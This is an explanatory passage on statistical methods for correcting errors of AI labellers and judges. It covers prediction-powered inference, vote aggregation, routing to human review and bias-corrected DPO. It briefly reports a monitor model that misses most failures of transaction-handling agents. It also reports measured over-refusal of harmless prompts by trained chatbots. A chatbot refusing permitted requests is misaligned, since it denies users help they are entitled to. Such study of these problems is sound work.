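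The formula assumes that the labeller makes errors at the same rates on the new collection as on the checked sample. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 checked pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. The researchers applied those rates to 65,704 pairs and acknowledged that they were assuming the rates stay constant.

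They also included the uncertainty of both rates in their confidence intervals, which matters because so few pairs were checked. Three false alarms in 94 is a rate of 3.2%, but the true rate could plausibly be 6%. If GPT-5.4 called 10% of pairs similar, the corrected share would be 8.1% with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, but only 4.9% with a rate of 6%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to divide the checked sample between true and false cases to make the interval as short as possible.

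*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction assumes a labeller better than guessing, with a detection rate above its false-alarm rate, and becomes unstable when the two rates are close. With a detection rate of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 45%, the formula divides by 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the share flagged moves the estimate by ten points.

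If a labeller misses most faults, a low count is also weak evidence that faults are rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. If a batch contains five faulty items and the labeller has a 20% chance of catching each one, it will flag none of them about a third of the time. If it never recognises that kind of fault, it will flag none of them, however many there are.

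### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

A developer who has human labels for a random part of the collection can do better than this correction. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023 for this situation. A later version, PPI++, estimates a rate as

human rate in the sample + λ × (model's rate in the whole collection − model's rate in the sample)

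Suppose people find 12% of 200 sampled comments toxic, while the model flags 15% of the sample but 12.5% of the whole collection. The sample probably has a higher share of toxic comments than the collection, so the estimate should fall below 12%. The weight λ sets how far it falls. With λ = 1, as in the original method, the estimate becomes 9.5%. PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and gives the model's labels less weight when they correlate weakly with the human ones.

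For the labeller in the toxicity example, the table compares the margins of error from 200 human labels and a very large number of model labels. The true rate is 10%.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| Correction with the detection and false-alarm rates | ±4.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±3.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ (0.62) | ±3.0 points |

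The best version is as precise as about 370 human labels alone. The correction with error rates does worse than using only the human labels, because it uses them only to measure the model's errors and discards the information they contain about the rate itself. This correction is still useful for a new collection without human labels, if the model's error rates are the same there.

Prediction-powered inference requires the human-labelled items to be a random sample of the collection and the human labels to be right. The model's errors don't have to be random.

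Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to analyses such as regressions, in which a researcher might relate hostility to an author's party, age and country. In its simplest form, it replaces the label of each item that people checked with

model's label + (human label − model's label) / probability that people checked the item

and leaves the other labels alone. If people check a random 5% of posts, and the model labels a harmless post 1 for "hostile", the corrected value is 1 + (0 − 1)/0.05 = −19. That would be absurd as a training label, but it makes the total right. Out of 20 such mistakes, people check one on average, and its −19 cancels the 19 wrong labels that nobody checked.

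*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) tested the method on 18 social science labelling tasks. Its estimates had low bias, and the confidence intervals contained the correct value about as often as they should. The method works even if people check some kinds of items more often than others, as long as the researcher knows each item's chance of being checked. It is sensitive to mistakes in the human labels, and it does not help someone who needs correct labels for individual texts.

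### Voting

Taking the majority of several labels for each item can make the final label more accurate. If five labellers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 94% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least three of them mislabel the same item.

Voting among five runs of the same model helps much less. Suppose a model misreads 15% of items on every run and makes occasional random mistakes on the rest, so it is right 80% of the time overall. Voting removes nearly all the random mistakes but none of the misreadings, so the majority of five runs is right 85% of the time, and a thousand runs would do no better. Results from real preference labels are consistent with a small effect. Averaging several chains of thought helped slightly in Anthropic's experiments and lowered agreement with people in Google's.

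Different models can also share errors. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) studied panels of 5 to 17 models. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' choices between chatbot replies, the majority vote of 17 models disagreed with the user 34% of the time. The majority of 17 independent labellers would be wrong that often only if each were right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Some of the disagreement must come from differences in users' tastes, but a panel of 17 was still wrong on 23% of items on MMLU, where the correct answers are known.

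Dawid and Skene's method estimates labellers' error rates without reference labels and can give more weight to the more accurate labellers. It can start by treating the majority vote as correct and estimating each labeller's detection and false-alarm rates against it. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each item's correct label is "yes", re-estimates the rates from the new probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

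Suppose the method finds that one labeller catches 90% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, while two others catch 60% and wrongly flag 40%. If toxic and harmless comments are equally common, and the good labeller calls a comment toxic while the other two call it harmless, the odds that it is toxic are (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6), or 4 to 1, so the method overrules the majority. But if the two weak labellers make the same mistakes, their frequent agreement makes both look more accurate than they are, and the method may side with them instead.

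### Sending doubtful items to people

A developer can also accept the labels that are probably right and have people label the rest. The simplest approach is to send people every item on which the model's confidence falls below a cut-off. This works only if the model makes more errors when its confidence is low. The developer has to choose the cut-off on one set of checked items and test it on another.

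Confidence doesn't reveal mistakes that a whole panel makes together. Ba and colleagues therefore estimate the risk that a single panel decision is wrong from three signals:

- how close the panel's predicted preference is to an even split
- how uncertain each model is, and how far its stated probability is from what the other models' answers predict
- how much the answers change when the replies swap places or the instructions become stricter

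They convert each signal to a percentile and combine the percentiles into a score between 0 and 1, without using correct labels. For example, an item at the 84th, 78th and 75th percentiles scores 0.79. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, every model preferred the reply the user rejected, but the score was still 0.97 because the panel's answers were unusually sensitive to changes in the conditions.

Across five datasets, the panels' majority decisions were wrong 27% of the time on average, but only 15% of the time among the half of items with the lowest risk scores. A simpler method achieved most of this gain by averaging the models' probabilities and accepting the half of items whose averages were furthest from 50%, where the error rate was 17%. Both methods need the probabilities of the answer tokens. Two of the datasets had only 83 and 40 test items.

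On MMLU, 6% of the labels in the accepted half were wrong. If people labelled the other half perfectly, about 3% of all the labels would be wrong, compared with 11% if people labelled a random half. Reviewers make mistakes, particularly on hard items, so the gain would be smaller in practice. The developer should also keep checking a random sample of the accepted items. Otherwise nobody will see the errors that the labeller makes with confidence, and the reviewed items will make the labeller look less accurate than it is.

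### Training on biased preferences

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the logic of prediction-powered inference to training. Their main method changes the loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO):

corrected loss = loss on AI labels − average of (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label)

The average over pairs with both human and AI labels estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss. If a different chatbot wrote those pairs, the method weights them by how likely their replies would be in the AI-labelled data. This weighting requires the probabilities that both chatbots give to each reply, and it cannot correct for kinds of replies that people never labelled.

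In most experiments, the researchers started with complete sets of preference labels, flipped 40% at random to imitate an AI labeller, and restored the correct labels for 20% of pairs. In the last row of the table, a small Qwen model supplied the AI labels and a larger one stood in for the human labellers. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. The figures are win rates against opponents that differ between tasks, so only figures within a row are comparable.

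| Task | Ordinary DPO on the mixed labels | Corrected DPO | DPO on all the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Conversation | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Conversation, small model's labels | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction recovered most of the loss from bad labels, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Randomly flipped labels lack the consistent bias that the method is meant to remove. The test with real model errors is more realistic, but its recovery was smaller and it used a model in place of people. The comparison also doesn't include a chatbot trained only on the 20% of pairs with correct labels, so we can't tell how much the AI labels added.

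The researchers' theory suggests that AI labels should help more when the AI and people disagree on fewer pairs. The number of human labels needed for a given accuracy falls in proportion to the share of pairs on which they disagree. If other sources of error are small, reducing disagreement from 40% to 10% would cut that number to about a quarter.

### Recording how each label came about

A preference label records which reply won but not why. Lyu and Rahmani split the decision into parts that a developer can check separately. For each prompt and reply, Llama 3.3 records a topic and answers nine yes/no questions, such as whether the prompt asks for step-by-step instructions and whether the reply is a refusal. Eight written rules turn these answers into one of five verdicts, and the reply whose verdict is higher in a fixed ranking wins.

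For instance, one prompt asked for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by lawyers. The model recorded that the topic was harmless, reply A was useful and reply B contained a refusal. The rules classified A as "helpful compliance" and B as "unjustified refusal", so A was labelled the better reply. If the developer later finds that one of the model's judgements was wrong, or changes a rule, a program can recalculate the affected labels without running the model again.

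The researchers reproduced all 465 preference labels in their training set from the records, which shows that the records are complete but not that the labels are right. Six people also answered the same questions as the model about 200 prompts. On whether a prompt asked for step-by-step instructions, the model's answers had a kappa of only 0.46 with the most common human answer. The model wrongly reported such a request in 43 prompts and never missed one. On sensitive topics, that mistake means that under the rules a refusal is rewarded and a useful answer counts as harmful. The developer can detect this tendency by counting the errors for each question in a separate two-by-two table. A direct yes/no verdict on each reply would have hidden it.

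The same Llama model reversed 93 of 443 preferences when asked directly for a verdict on each reply. The researchers trained one set of chatbots on the rule-based labels for these pairs and another on the direct labels. The chatbots trained on rule-based labels refused 40.5% of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, while those trained on direct labels refused 45.6%. Both sets refused about 85% of toxic prompts. The comparison may have favoured the rule-based method, which had helped select the pairs. The test also cut replies off at 200 tokens and counted only refusals, so it doesn't show whether the extra answers were useful or safe.
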